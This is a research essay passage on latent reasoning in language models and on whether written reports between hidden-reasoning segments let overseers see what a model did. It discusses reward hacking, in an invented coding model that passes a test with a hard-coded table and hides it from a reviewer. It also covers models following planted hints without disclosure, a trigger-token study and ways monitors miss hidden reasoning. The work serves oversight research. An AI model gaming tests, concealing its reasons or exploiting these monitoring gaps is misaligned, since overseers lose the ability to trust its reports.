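With q for the question, z for the latent vectors and Rᵢ for the report at the end of segment i, the summarising loop becomes

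(q, Rᵢ₋₁) → z₁, …, zₖ → Rᵢ

The architecture determines what the program has to delete. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) counts the KV cache as one kind of hidden state. Models with "linear attention" instead keep a matrix of fixed size, which they update as they process text. If a model has layers of both kinds, clearing only the cache still lets information bypass the report through the matrix.

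The setting k determines how much the model can compute between reports. Current latent reasoners gain little from more than about six steps. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) briefly trained a one-billion-parameter model with different numbers of steps. Its score on the GSM8K school math problems rose from 18.1% with two steps to 31.7% with six, and was 31.5% with eight. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) gave Coconut between 6 and 21 steps, and its accuracy stayed between 31.3% and 33.5%. Longer segments are also slower to train, because backpropagation has to run through every latent step in turn. An experiment with today's models would therefore involve only about as much hidden computation as a school arithmetic problem takes.

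The report's maximum length, m, limits how much information can pass. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 16.6, so 100 tokens carry at most about 1,660 bits. A hidden vector of 2,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 32,000 bits. The reader may need very little of this (the 30 minutes that Carmen's crosswords took fit into one or two tokens), so a small m may do no harm. A large m creates a different problem. Each token of a report can build on the ones before it, so a model allowed 500 tokens could make little use of its latent steps and solve the problem in the report. The report would then be an ordinary chain of thought, which an overseer could hardly object to, but the latent phase would serve no purpose.

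Whether the later computation can still see the question matters at least as much. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) describes the same issue for latent vectors: the later computation usually sees both the question and the latent state, so its output can look plausible even when the latent state has lost part of the task. A reader that still has the question can likewise make up for a poor report. If the designer removes the question, the report has to use some of its m tokens to restate the task. Splitting the task between segments avoids this. In the puzzle with four letters in four boxes, the first segment could see swaps 1 to 10 and the second only swaps 11 to 20. The second segment would then need the arrangement after swap 10, which it couldn't work out from its own swaps.

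The simplest option is for the same model to write and read the reports, but it could develop private habits for doing so, as in Markovian training. Using a frozen copy as the reader reduces this risk, although the writer can still adapt to the copy, and the copy must already be able to continue from a report. A different model is probably more useful for occasionally testing whether the reports contain codes than as a permanent part of the system.

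Training would need two methods. Within a segment, the latent vectors change smoothly with the weights, so backpropagation can run from the words of the report back through all k steps. It can't pass through the sampled text to the next segment, so reinforcement learning has to take over there, as it does in Markovian training. The writer's part of the gradient would be

E[A · ∇ ln u_θ(report | q, z_θ)]

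where A is the advantage the report earned, u_θ is the writer, and the latent vectors z_θ depend on the weights θ. If a report helped the reader, the update would also reinforce the hidden reasoning that led to it.

Reports might even make latent reasoners easier to train with reinforcement learning, because they would provide intermediate words to reinforce. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) cites two groups that found that reinforcement learning improved latent reasoners little or not at all. One group explained that the algorithm works by raising the probability of intermediate words, which latent reasoners don't write.

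### Thinking States

The nearest system is the one that Amos and colleagues built, called Thinking States. The model writes short thoughts while it is still reading the problem. The program splits the input into chunks of a few tokens, and the following happens for each chunk:

1. Just after the first layer, the model adds a "state" to the chunk's vectors. The state comes from the previous thought.
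2. The chunk passes through the remaining layers.
3. Near the top, a small extra network called the thinking block reads the chunk's vectors and writes a thought in words. If there is nothing to work out yet, it writes only an end marker.
4. Another small network, the compression block, turns those words into the state for the next chunk.

In symbols, with X for a chunk's own vectors, Z for the words of a thought and C for the compression block,

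input to chunk i + 1 = Xᵢ₊₁ + C(Zᵢ₊₁)

The compression block receives only the words of the thought, so the state can't contain anything the thought leaves out. In one example, the problem begins "Derrick has a bakery that makes 10 dozen doughnuts every day", and the model writes "10*12=120". After reading that each doughnut costs $2, it writes "120*2=240", and after the question about sales in June, it writes "240*30=7200".

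Here the model's own words do feed back into its hidden computation. But each chunk can also attend to all the earlier ones through the KV cache, so the model could use "10 dozen" again instead of the 120.

The cache provides only a limited way around the written thoughts, because a result that first appears near the top of the network still has to go through a written thought before the lower layers can build on it. When Amos and colleagues moved the thinking block to shallower layers, accuracy fell by up to almost 20 points, which suggests that much of the accuracy depends on returning results from the top of the network to the bottom. However, an ordinary chain of thought also returns results this way through its written text. Thinking States has no latent phase in which reasoning could run for k steps without words. Each thought draws on only a single pass through the layers, so there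 is much less to report than in the proposed design.

The model also learned to write its thoughts by imitating examples, not because the thoughts were useful. Amos and colleagues took existing worked solutions and had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mark the earliest point in each math problem at which each step could follow. They then trained the thinking block to reproduce those steps. During training, the program fed the annotated thoughts into the next chunk in place of the model's own, which made training fast because all the chunks could be processed in parallel. The words keep their ordinary meaning because the model imitates the annotated thoughts. We don't know whether they would have stayed readable if the model had learned to write them only because they were useful. Amos and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as a next step, which would begin to answer this question.

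On school math problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 42.2% with Thinking States, 60.5% with a written chain of thought, 34.1% when it answered immediately and 32.7% with Coconut. Thinking States was 2.7 times as fast as the chain of thought. On questions that require combining two facts, Thinking States matched the chain of thought (54.9% against 54.8% in one version) and was about a fifth faster.

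The state-tracking results are more relevant to premise 2, that the later steps need the information. In the parity task, a coin starts on heads, two people flip it or leave it, and the model must give the coin's final state. In the other task, the model tracks several variables through a series of sums. The researchers trained a smaller model on sequences of up to 10, 20 or 40 operations and tested it on sequences from that length up to 100.

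| Task and longest training sequence | Immediate answer | Chain of thought | Thinking States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 10 operations | 54.7% | 12.4% | 98.4% |
| Parity, 40 operations | 59.6% | 64.4% | 100% |
| Variables, 10 operations | 2.2% | 6.8% | 33.8% |
| Variables, 40 operations | 2.2% | 87.8% | 97.7% |

The 12.4% is far below chance, so the chain-of-thought model probably often failed to give a usable answer at lengths it had never seen. The model that answered immediately is a more informative comparison. It could also attend to all the earlier operations, but it did little better than chance on parity. The cache alone was evidently not enough, so the final answer very likely depends on the written states here. The comparison is not conclusive, because the immediate-answer model was also never trained on the intermediate states. Changing "heads" to "tails" in one thought and checking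 whether the final answer flips would settle the question, but the experiments did not include this test.

The model made some errors because it wrote its thoughts before it reached the question. In a problem about a building with 15 floors of 8 units each, three quarters of them occupied, it correctly wrote that there were 120 units, that 90 were occupied and that 30 were not. But the last sentence asked for the number of unoccupied units per floor, which is 2, and the model answered 30. When the researchers put the final question at the start of every problem the model had got wrong, overall accuracy rose to 48.7%, though the change could not have lowered the score because they retried only the failures. A writer whose reader will get new input has the same problem, because it has to predict what the reader will need.

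### Explanations that nothing reads

In SELR ("self-explainable latent reasoning"), a method from Zhao and colleagues, a model reasons in latent vectors and then puts them into words. The model reads a question, takes six latent steps and answers. In a separate pass, it receives the same latent vectors, without the question, and an instruction to write out the reasoning they encode. The vectors therefore have to contain everything the explanation needs. Training adds two losses, one for the answer and one for matching a worked solution.

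The explanation loss, which makes latent vectors easier to describe, seems to help the model, at least at this scale. SELR scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 30.8% for Coconut and 64.1% for written steps. Leaving out the explanation loss in the first stage of training lowered SELR's score to 38.0%.

But the model doesn't use the explanation in any later computation. It computes its answer from the question and the latent vectors, and would give the same answer if nobody decoded the explanation. In one of the paper's examples, Tom's ship sails from 1 to 4 PM at 10 miles per hour and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the question is how long the return takes. The decoded explanation is "4-1=3", "3\*10=30", "30/6=5", which is right. The model answered 2, though a reader working from this text alone would almost certainly have answered 5.

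For a version of SELR that answers questions about images, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well the explanations fitted the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best variant averaged 0.53 when the answer was correct and 0.24 when it was wrong. They take this gap as a sign that the explanations reflect real reasoning. The gap would also appear if the decoder wrote a good textbook solution every time, because such a solution fits correct answers but not wrong ones, as in the Tom's ship example. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes the vectors decodable but doesn't guarantee that the text is faithful.

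SELR could become a test of the proposal with fairly little work. The program would delete the question and the latent vectors, give the decoded text to a fresh copy of the model, and reward the text when the copy answers correctly.

Other systems use text to shape hidden reasoning and then drop it. Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, add "memory blocks" after the question. These are fixed strings of special tokens with no meaning of their own, which give the model positions at which to compute. In the first stage of training, the model has to predict the next step of a worked solution from the blocks so far. In the second stage the written steps disappear, and the model has to predict the final answer after every block instead:

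loss = −Σₖ αₖ ln p(answer | question, blocks 1 to k)

where the weights αₖ are larger for later blocks.

Even in the first stage, later blocks cannot read the written steps. The researchers blocked this deliberately, because a model that can read the previous step in words has less need to compute it in the blocks. The proposal has the opposite aim, which is to make later computation depend on the words and to remove the hidden state.

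The finished model, with one billion parameters, scored 42.1% on GSM8K, compared with 36.9% for Coconut and 49.1% for written steps. It began its answer after 16 milliseconds, compared with 108 for Coconut and 420 for written steps. At the end of the first stage, its accuracy was around 27%. That stage trains the blocks to predict steps, and only the second trains every block to give the answer, so the lower score doesn't mean that describable blocks are worse for reasoning. Nothing in training keeps the blocks describable after the second stage.

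*CoLT* (2026) takes a similar approach with models that handle images. It uses written steps to supervise the latent vectors during training, but the finished model writes no steps. Each latent step can attend to all the earlier ones. *INTACT* (2026) lists two more systems with decoders. SIM-CoT uses its decoder to supervise each latent step, and LaDiR can reconstruct readable steps from blocks of latent vectors.

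Some systems mix latent and written reasoning. *LaTER* (2026) takes several latent steps, then writes an ordinary chain of thought, and keeps the KV cache from the latent phase so that the written part can use it. Deleting that cache at the right moment would turn it into something like one round of the proposed loop, with the question still available to the model. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes other systems, such as SpiralThinker and LiteReason, that alternate between words and latent steps. They are designed to avoid writing out steps that don't need words, which doesn't require cutting the hidden path.

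### Latent steps that make no difference

A report on hidden reasoning makes sense only if the hidden reasoning did something, and in current models it often doesn't. Dilgren and Wiegreffe investigated why models did well on logic puzzles without needing the latent phase. They trained versions that could use the same weights to answer immediately, with written steps or with latent steps. On the logic puzzles, Coconut's latent steps gave no advantage over answering immediately, and CODI's made a difference of at most 0.4 points. The earlier advantage had come from training on worked solutions, not from the latent steps.

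Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed the latent phase from several versions of GPT-2. One used fixed, learned pause tokens instead of the vectors that Coconut feeds back. Another used Coconut but mixed up the stages of its training.

| Version | Graph puzzles: with → without latent phase | Arithmetic: with → without latent phase |
|---|---|---|
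| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |

Coconut depends heavily on its latent steps for arithmetic and hardly at all for the puzzles. The mixed version did better at arithmetic without them. But Aswal and colleagues warn against classifying latent steps as either used or unused. On the graph puzzles, greatly amplifying certain directions in Coconut's vectors still changed some answers, so the vectors can influence the model even when it can solve the puzzles without them.

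Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make latent steps matter more. Kshirsagar trained a 14-billion-parameter model to explain and choose chess moves, replaced part of its written reasoning with latent vectors, and then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for good legal moves. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, but the improvement came from changes to the model's weights rather than greater use of the latent vectors. Replacing those vectors with a single fixed vector, or with random noise of the same size, had no measurable effect before or after this training. Removing them reduced performance slightly. Only setting them to exactly zero caused a large drop, to 1% legal moves before reinforcement learning and 9% after, and zeros are also the replacement least like anything the model had seen.

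The same model's explanations of its chess moves suggest what a report might look like in such a case, although they were not reports on latent vectors. Before reinforcement learning stopped this, the model sometimes announced a checkmate that wasn't on the board, and it justified these claims in nearly the same words on unrelated boards. On a measure of text similarity, the false explanations scored 0.68 with one another, while explanations of real moves scored 0.27. The false explanations were fluent and sounded specific, but they were nearly independent of the position.

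Even latent steps that do matter can differ from the steps one would expect. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small CODI model on chains of the form

new value = old value × next input + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. With two or three such steps, they could find every intermediate value in the model's hidden states. With four or more, they could reliably find only the last one or two. The final input mostly bypassed the latent vectors and joined the result just before the answer.

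Liang and Pan attribute this to early values often ceasing to affect the result. If the next input is 10, the old values 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the model doesn't need to retain which one it had. With a prime modulus, different old values lead to the same result only when the input is zero, so this shortcut is mostly unavailable. In those cases, the intermediate values could largely no longer be detected, and accuracy dropped.

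Suppose this model had to report on a chain of seven steps. A textbook account would list all the intermediate values. That might help a reader, but it would describe steps that the model had apparently not taken in that form. If the latent phase was idle, the true report would be something like "I had the answer by the time I finished reading", and few training texts would teach a model to write that.

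A test of the proposed design should therefore first remove the latent steps and see whether the reports get worse. If they don't, the model is doing its reasoning while it reads the question or writes the report, and the report is not an account of latent reasoning. The proposed design may do better on this test than the models above, which were small and had the whole question in view, and most of whose tasks were easy enough to solve in other ways. Taking away the question and the cache removes some of those other ways. But as Aswal and colleagues point out, making a model depend more on its latent thoughts does not by itself show that those thoughts are faithful reasoning.

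### Reading the vectors directly

If researchers could read latent vectors, they would not have to make the model describe them. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?*, a forum post, argues that written reasoning will become unreadable anyway in very capable systems. Developers train a model's outputs heavily, and because the same weights produce the reasoning, that training changes how the model reasons in words. Latent vectors look nothing like outputs, so they may be less affected. They may also hold a whole thought in one place, where an interpretability tool could find it, instead of spreading it over many tokens that refer to one another. The post opens with an estimate that its main point has about an 80% chance of being false.

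iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* adds an argument about deception, while still leaning towards the view that latent reasoning is worse for safety. Many models have good control over the text of their reasoning, so a model that had some reason to write a misleading chain of thought could easily do so. A latent vector has no human-readable surface to manipulate, and models probably have less control over how a tool will interpret it.

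Some evidence suggests that latent vectors can be read directly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered reasoning steps from them without using a worked solution. They guess which sum a vector encodes, change one number in the question, and check whether the top-ranked number in the vector changes to the new result. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they assembled a full chain of such steps for 67% of correct answers when every check had to succeed, and for 93% when one check in three was enough.

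*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) reports the most direct test for safety purposes. Ramjee trained GPT-2 with Coconut on 10,000 stories about moral choices. A special token in the prompt made the model go through immoral reasoning but still choose the moral action. Adding a second token made it choose the immoral action. With only the first token, 91.7% of the outputs were moral, close to the 94.2% without any special token. Ramjee then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the latent vectors, to distinguish prompts with both tokens from prompts with only the second. The probe also distinguished prompts with only the first token from ordinary ones, with 89.4% accuracy at the first latent vector, falling to 58.3% at the sixth.

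If this holds up, it gives probes an advantage over reports. A report contains what its reader needs, which here would be only the chosen action. With a probe, the overseer can look for what they want to know, whether or not any later step uses it. This would avoid premise 4 entirely.

However, the probe may have detected a trace of the first special token instead of immoral reasoning, because that token was in every prompt the probe had to flag and in no others, in both training and the test. If the trace fades, that would also explain why accuracy falls from one vector to the next. Adding another token that appeared just as often but left the reasoning unchanged would separate the two explanations. The probe also needed thousands of labelled examples of the behaviour it was trained to detect, which an overseer would not have for a problem nobody had anticipated.

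The main objection to direct reading is that the model may not use the patterns we can read. Aswal and colleagues looked for patterns that earlier researchers had taken as signs of latent reasoning, such as intermediate results in CODI's vectors, and found them in models that lacked the mechanism supposed to produce them. The version with pause tokens showed more of the expected intermediate results than CODI did, although it was much worse at arithmetic. They call latent thoughts "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". Dilgren and Wiegreffe's checks are stronger than simple decoding because they show that a vector depends on the numbers in the question, but they don't show that the model's answer depends on that vector.

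Direct reading also works worst in the cases where an overseer would most want it. The share of chains that Dilgren and Wiegreffe verified was up to 62 percentage points lower when the answer was wrong, and up to 49 points lower in the Llama version of Coconut than in the smaller GPT-2 version. When *KaVa* (2025), another latent reasoner, was trained on solutions written as short equations, its vectors often decoded into the same steps its teacher had written. The match was weaker when the solutions were longer and written in ordinary sentences.

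Tools that answer questions in English about latent vectors are at an early stage. The iter.ca notes describe one that was trained on a CODI model and gave interpretations that were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, the tool gave the final answer, 72, probably because all the training tasks had involved the final answer. A commenter on the forum post doubted that latent vectors compress whole thoughts, and pointed out that most of a model's reasoning happens between layers whether or not it writes tokens.

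The two approaches can be used together, because the program can save each segment's latent vectors before deleting them from the model's context. If the report gives 45 minutes for Carmen's crosswords but the saved vectors decode to 10, 3 and 30, an overseer has a reason to distrust the report, and no experiment on the reader could have provided that reason.

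## Why a report that later steps need can still misdescribe the reasoning

Suppose a segment ends with the report "x = 7; now divide by 3". The model may have found the 7 by subtracting 14 from 21, by trying numbers until one worked, or by looking in a file of answers. The next segment would do the same division in each case. Premise 4 of the proposal is that the information later steps need includes what an overseer wants to know. But here the next segment needs only the number, so an overseer can't tell from the report whether the model cheated. This is true even if nothing bypasses the report and every word in it has its ordinary meaning.

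Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, make a similar point about ordinary written reasoning. They regard it as *state*, which a computation stores so that it can continue, rather than as a log of what has already happened. Different computations can lead to the same state, so you can't tell from the state which one took place. Their example is the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on), each of which can be computed from the ones before it. A program that computes 42 this way needs the earlier numbers, but few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of how it got there. Levy and colleagues also imagine a program that does the task just as well while writing down only every second number and recomputing the missing ones each time.

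A language model has been compared to a person at a whiteboard whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can write one word between wipes. The person may do several calculations mentally and write down only the last result. In the proposed design, each ten-second interval corresponds to a whole segment of hidden reasoning.

### Descriptions and instructions

An invented programming task shows what this can mean for an overseer. A shop charges £2 for every started kilogram of a parcel, but its program rounds weights down instead of up. One test expects a charge of £6 for a parcel of 2.5 kg and gets £4. A coding model that reasons in hidden vectors considers two ways to make the test pass. It could correct the rounding function, but 14 other parts of the program use that function, and the change might break some of them. Or it could add a table of fixed charges that contains £6 for 2.5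 kg, and have the program look there first. A parcel of 2.7 kg would still cost £4. The model's training rewarded it for passing tests, and it settles on the table. Its report reads:

"Next, add a table of fixed charges to charges.py, starting with £6 for 2.5 kg. Check the table before using the formula, then run the tests."

The next segment does this, and the test passes. The report is complete as an instruction because it gets the reader to take the right next step, but it leaves out parts of the reasoning: the rounding error, the other option and the reason for the choice. Nothing in it is false, but an overseer could easily mistake the table for a normal feature, since many shops have fixed charges.

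Editing this report would show that later steps depend on it, but the result would be the same whether the writer had chosen the table for a good reason or a bad one. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) similarly cautions that showing a model relies on its ordinary chain of thought doesn't guarantee that it has put all the relevant internal computation into words.

An accurate description can also be a bad instruction. In Cao and Xie's multiplication experiment, one untrained summary correctly stated the current problem but led the solver to stop there, while the trained summaries prompted it to continue.

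In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that written rationales are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Erasing everything except the report makes the text necessary for the model's later work, but it doesn't answer their objection, which is about whether the text explains the earlier work.

### When the writer has to give its reason

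Whether the coding model has to write down its reason depends on what the next segment will be asked to do.

| The next segment's task | Does it need to know why the writer chose the table? |
|---|---|
| Add the table and run the tests | No |
| Pass another test, which expects £10 for 4.2 kg | No, it can add an entry to the table |
| Correct the charges for all weights | No, it can find the rounding error by reading the program |
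| Decide whether to keep the table after someone has corrected the rounding | Yes |

In the last case, the segment should delete the table if it was a workaround for the rounding error, but keep it if the shop had agreed on fixed charges. The program looks the same either way. The report has to include a reason when the right action depends on whether that reason still holds and the reader can't learn the reason any other way.

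A task that asks for an explanation doesn't necessarily have this effect. Suppose the next segment has to write a note to the shop's staff about the change. It could read the program and make up a plausible reason for the table. Unless the note's grader knows the real reason, a plausible one will earn the same reward.

The report would have to reveal more if a different model read it. If the reader is a copy of the writer, "Make the 2.5 kg test pass" may be enough, because the copy will probably choose the table again. A model with different training might correct the rounding instead, so the writer would have to ask for the table. The report would then include the action, but not the reason for it. If the other model refused to add the table without a reason, training would favour any reason that persuaded it, even a false one.

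### What the next segment can work out again

These cases follow a general rule. Let F be some fact about the hidden reasoning, R the rest of the report, and V everything else the reader can see. The value of including F is

G(F) = E[reward | R with F, V] − E[reward | R without F, V]

where E stands for the average over many runs. Training pushes F into the report only if G(F) is greater than the cost of the extra words, which may come from the KL penalty or from leaving less room for other facts. G(F) is close to zero if F makes no difference to what a successful reader does. It is also close to zero if the reader can easily recover F from the question, the files or its own weights. The overseer's interest in F doesn't appear in the formula at all.

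For example, suppose knowing about the rounding error helps only if the shop later asks for correct charges on all parcels, which happens in one run in ten. If it raises the chance of success in those runs from 40% to 80%, because the model doesn't have to spend time finding the error again, then G(F) is 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04. A short report will leave out the rounding error to make room for any other fact with a higher G.

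Particular past events are hard to recover. If the writer had tried to correct the rounding and nine tests had broken, the next segment could get this information only from the report or by repeating the experiment. "Correcting the rounding broke nine tests" would therefore be worth including.

The same holds for a plan that depends on such events. Suppose the writer had read a message, since erased, saying that the reviewer only opens charges.py, and planned to hide the table in another file. For a single edit, the report would only have to name the other file. But if the model will make many more edits that the writer can't list in advance, the report has to include either the fact about the reviewer or a rule such as "keep these changes out of charges.py". Either would give an overseer who reads it good reason to investigate.

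A standing disposition is different, because each segment can form it again from the weights they all share. The coding model's inclination to do whatever passes the tests is one such disposition, and it comes from training. If a copy of the model would choose the table 95% of the time anyway, learning that the writer chose it provides only log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.07 bits, of information. If the copy would choose it half the time, learning this provides one bit, which the words "add a table" already convey. The message about the reviewer carries about 10 bits if it was one of a thousand equally likely things the writer could have learned.

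So the bottleneck is better at exposing a scheme that depends on particular facts than at exposing a bad habit. Habits are easier to find in other ways, such as giving the model many similar tasks and seeing how often it takes the shortcut. This works less well if the habit appears only in rare circumstances that the experimenter doesn't think to test.

### Evidence from planted hints

Experiments on ordinary chains of thought support part of this rule. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated an earlier test of Google's Gemini models, this time using eleven models from six families. For each model, they chose 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer, and planted a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Simple hints stated the wrong answer, while complex hints gave a rule from which the model had to calculate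 it.

With simple hints, the models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that answer by chance. With complex hints, the difference fell to nearly zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but almost always disclosed it. According to the original Gemini study, a model has to write out a calculation it can't do silently, so following a complex hint leaves a visible trace. Dhoot and colleagues point out that the drop could also occur because a model is less likely to follow a hint when it has to reason about it openly, and their experiment can't rule this out.

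Models also differ in when they need to write out their reasoning. When the hint required multiplying large numbers, GPT-5.5 decoded it correctly 44 to 56 percentage points more often with written reasoning than without. For Opus 4.8, the difference was at most 12 points.

A model that reasons in hidden vectors may lose this safeguard. It could decode the complex hint during its latent phase and then report "The answer is (B)", which is all the next segment needs.

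More encouragingly, models often mentioned a hint even when they could have decoded it silently. For every combination of model and complex hint type, the model followed the hint without mentioning it in at most 30% of cases. The formula for G(F) therefore gives only the information that the bottleneck forces into a report, and a report may contain more. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that models mention these hints because of training after pretraining, and warn that they could stop doing so if developers trained them against a monitor.

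One study followed a single model family, OLMo-3, through its training, using simple hints. After fine-tuning on worked examples, the model followed hints most often but was also most open about doing so. It often derived the right answer, noticed that the hint disagreed, and described giving in to the hint. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some responses over others, it followed hints less often. When it followed one, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own insight. These impressions come from reading one family's transcripts, but they show that training can change how a model describes its reasons while some of the behaviour remains.

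### Which errors training corrects

The best argument for the proposal is that a false report causes an error in the model's own next step. Before Viteri and colleagues trained Llama to answer from its written reasoning alone, one of its chains of thought listed the numbers in an addition problem and gave their sum as 2,314. The problems had fifteen numbers below 100, which can't add up to more than 1,485. A model that relies on that sum will get the answer wrong. After training, the model wrote correct running totals, such as "6 + 89 = 95" and then "95 + 38 = 133", although *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* describes no reward for the individual steps.

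The argument is stronger when the writer can't predict what the reader will need. If the next segment may have to extend the table, correct the formula or deal with an unrelated fault, an accurate account of the program is the safest report. A falsehood that is harmless in one task may do harm in another, and working out which ones are harmless would take effort and earn no reward. After training on many different tasks, a model might report accurately out of habit, even about things no reader needs.

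False reasons are risky too. If the coding model wrote that the shop had agreed on fixed charges, the next segment might waste time looking for the full price list. Leaving out the reason avoids this risk, so training would probably produce omissions more often than invented reasons.

All this applies only to errors that affect the reward, as some false statements in the coding model's report would and others would not:

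| False statement | Effect on the next segment | Does the reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| "A 2.5 kg parcel should cost £5" | It enters the wrong charge, and the test fails | Yes |
| "Correcting the rounding broke no tests" (it broke nine) | It corrects the rounding and breaks nine tests | Yes |
| "I compared several designs before choosing the table" | None | No |
| "The table also gives the right charge for other weights" | It adds the table and stops, as it would have anyway | No |

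The first two statements are about the task, and the reader acts on them. The third is about the writer's reasoning, which the reader doesn't need. The fourth is about the task and could cost the shop money, but the tests don't cover other weights. Training would reinforce this report because the test passed. Better tests would fix the problem with the fourth statement but not the problem with the third.

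*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recalls a more general warning that when developers train a model to produce words alongside some process, people tend to read the words as a report on that process, even though nothing in the training justifies this. Training with a bottleneck does justify reading the report as a guide to what the model will do next. If the coding model writes that it will add a table, an overseer can expect a table.

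Levy and colleagues see a tension even if trainers knew which description of the earlier reasoning was true and could reward it. The same words would have to support the later computation and explain the reasoning to people. The wording that works best for the computation might be hard for people to understand, while a clear narrative might leave out something the computation needs.

### Opaque serial depth

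How much a report leaves out also depends on how much hidden reasoning comes before it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring this by *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an intermediate result that people can interpret.

To calculate it, they describe the model as a circuit, a network of simple operations on one or two numbers each. Operations that can run at the same time count only once, because the measure concerns steps that have to wait for earlier ones. For each interpretable point u in the circuit, let f_u be the function that computes u from the interpretable points before it. Then

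opaque serial depth = the maximum, over all u, of Depth(f_u)

where Depth is the number of steps in the longest path through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the function. Without the limit on size, a gigantic lookup table could make any computation look shallow.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, one to multiply the input by a weight and one to apply a simple function. The second takes four steps, one to multiply, two to add four numbers in pairs, and one to apply the function again. The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add. The total depth is 9. If people could interpret the values after the first hidden layer, the longest opaque stretch would be the last seven steps.

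In an ordinary transformer, every written token counts as interpretable, so the opaque serial depth is that of a single pass through the layers. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 4,490. Redwood Research got 1,954 for the same model, mainly because it counted more complicated operations as one step. Figures are comparable only if they are calculated under the same rules.

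Redwood Research also sets more specific conditions for what counts as interpretable. The model must have learned to produce output at that point from material humans can understand, later training must not have added new kinds of output, and nobody may have directly trained the model to treat the tokens as a different type of data. An ordinary written report meets these conditions, but a latent vector doesn't. The depth of a model like Coconut is the number of latent steps multiplied by the depth of one pass. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 1,954 per pass, so it would reach 17,586 in nine latent steps. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

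A report shortens the stretch of opaque computation only if the program also erases the hidden state. Otherwise, ten segments of 100 latent steps can form one hidden computation of 1,000 steps, whatever the model writes in between. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) describes an extreme case. In some designs that run the same layers repeatedly and share a KV cache between the repetitions, the written tokens could be arbitrary filler while the real reasoning takes place in the cache.

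### Long and short segments

When the hidden state is erased, the length of a segment determines how much reasoning each report has to cover. A 100-token report has ten tokens for each latent step after 10 steps, but only one token for every ten steps after 1,000.

Shorter segments turn some of the reasoning into information that later steps need. In short segments, the coding model couldn't check all 14 uses of the rounding function before its next report, so it would have to write something like "Checked 6 of the 14 uses; correcting the rounding would break 2 of them". An overseer would then know that the model had considered the proper solution, and could ask why it added a table instead. In one long segment, the model could finish the whole comparison and report only the instruction to add the table.

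Redwood Research notes the same effect when discussing whether to paraphrase a model's reasoning to remove hidden codes. If the paraphrasing is infrequent, the model can finish its hidden reasoning between paraphrases and state the result in plain words. The next paraphrase will then remove the hidden steps but preserve the result.

Short segments help most with tasks that need a lot of serial reasoning. Redwood Research hopes that these include many of the most worrying tasks, such as secretly setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company. Complexity theory offers some support for this hope. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, low-depth circuits can't solve certain planning problems if widely believed conjectures hold. But Redwood Research accepts that a model can do some bad things without much hidden serial reasoning, and choosing the table may well be one. The model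 can compare two options in parallel, and its preference for passing tests is already in the weights. A single forward pass could be enough to make the choice, so even very short segments might not reveal the reason for it.

Low opaque serial depth also isn't evidence that the text is informative, because the calculation assumes that the text is interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows how much the result depends on this assumption. DiffusionGemma produces many tokens at once and revises them in repeated steps. Its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people can't interpret what it passes between steps, but only 1.1 times if they can. Redwood Research's version of the measure counts text as interpretable even if training has made it garbled, so that developers can calculate the depth before they train a model.

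Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that even an interpretable intermediate result is only a snapshot of part of the computation, "far from an explanation of the algorithm involved". They argue that chains of thought often do explain the reasoning, because models imitate how people write down their own. The depth figure doesn't measure this tendency, and another architecture could lose it without any increase in depth.

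To test whether reports accurately describe the writer's reasons, experimenters need to control those reasons. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe tests in which researchers change a model's prompt in some runs and a judge tries to identify those runs from the text. For the coding model, half of the runs could include a price list with a fixed charge of £6 for 2.5 kg, which would make the table a proper solution, and the other half could include only the failing test. The program would withhold the price list from both the next segment and the judge. If the writer produced the same instruction in both conditions, the next segment would do equally well in both, but the judge could only guess which runs had included the price list.

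## When a text carries information that its meaning does not

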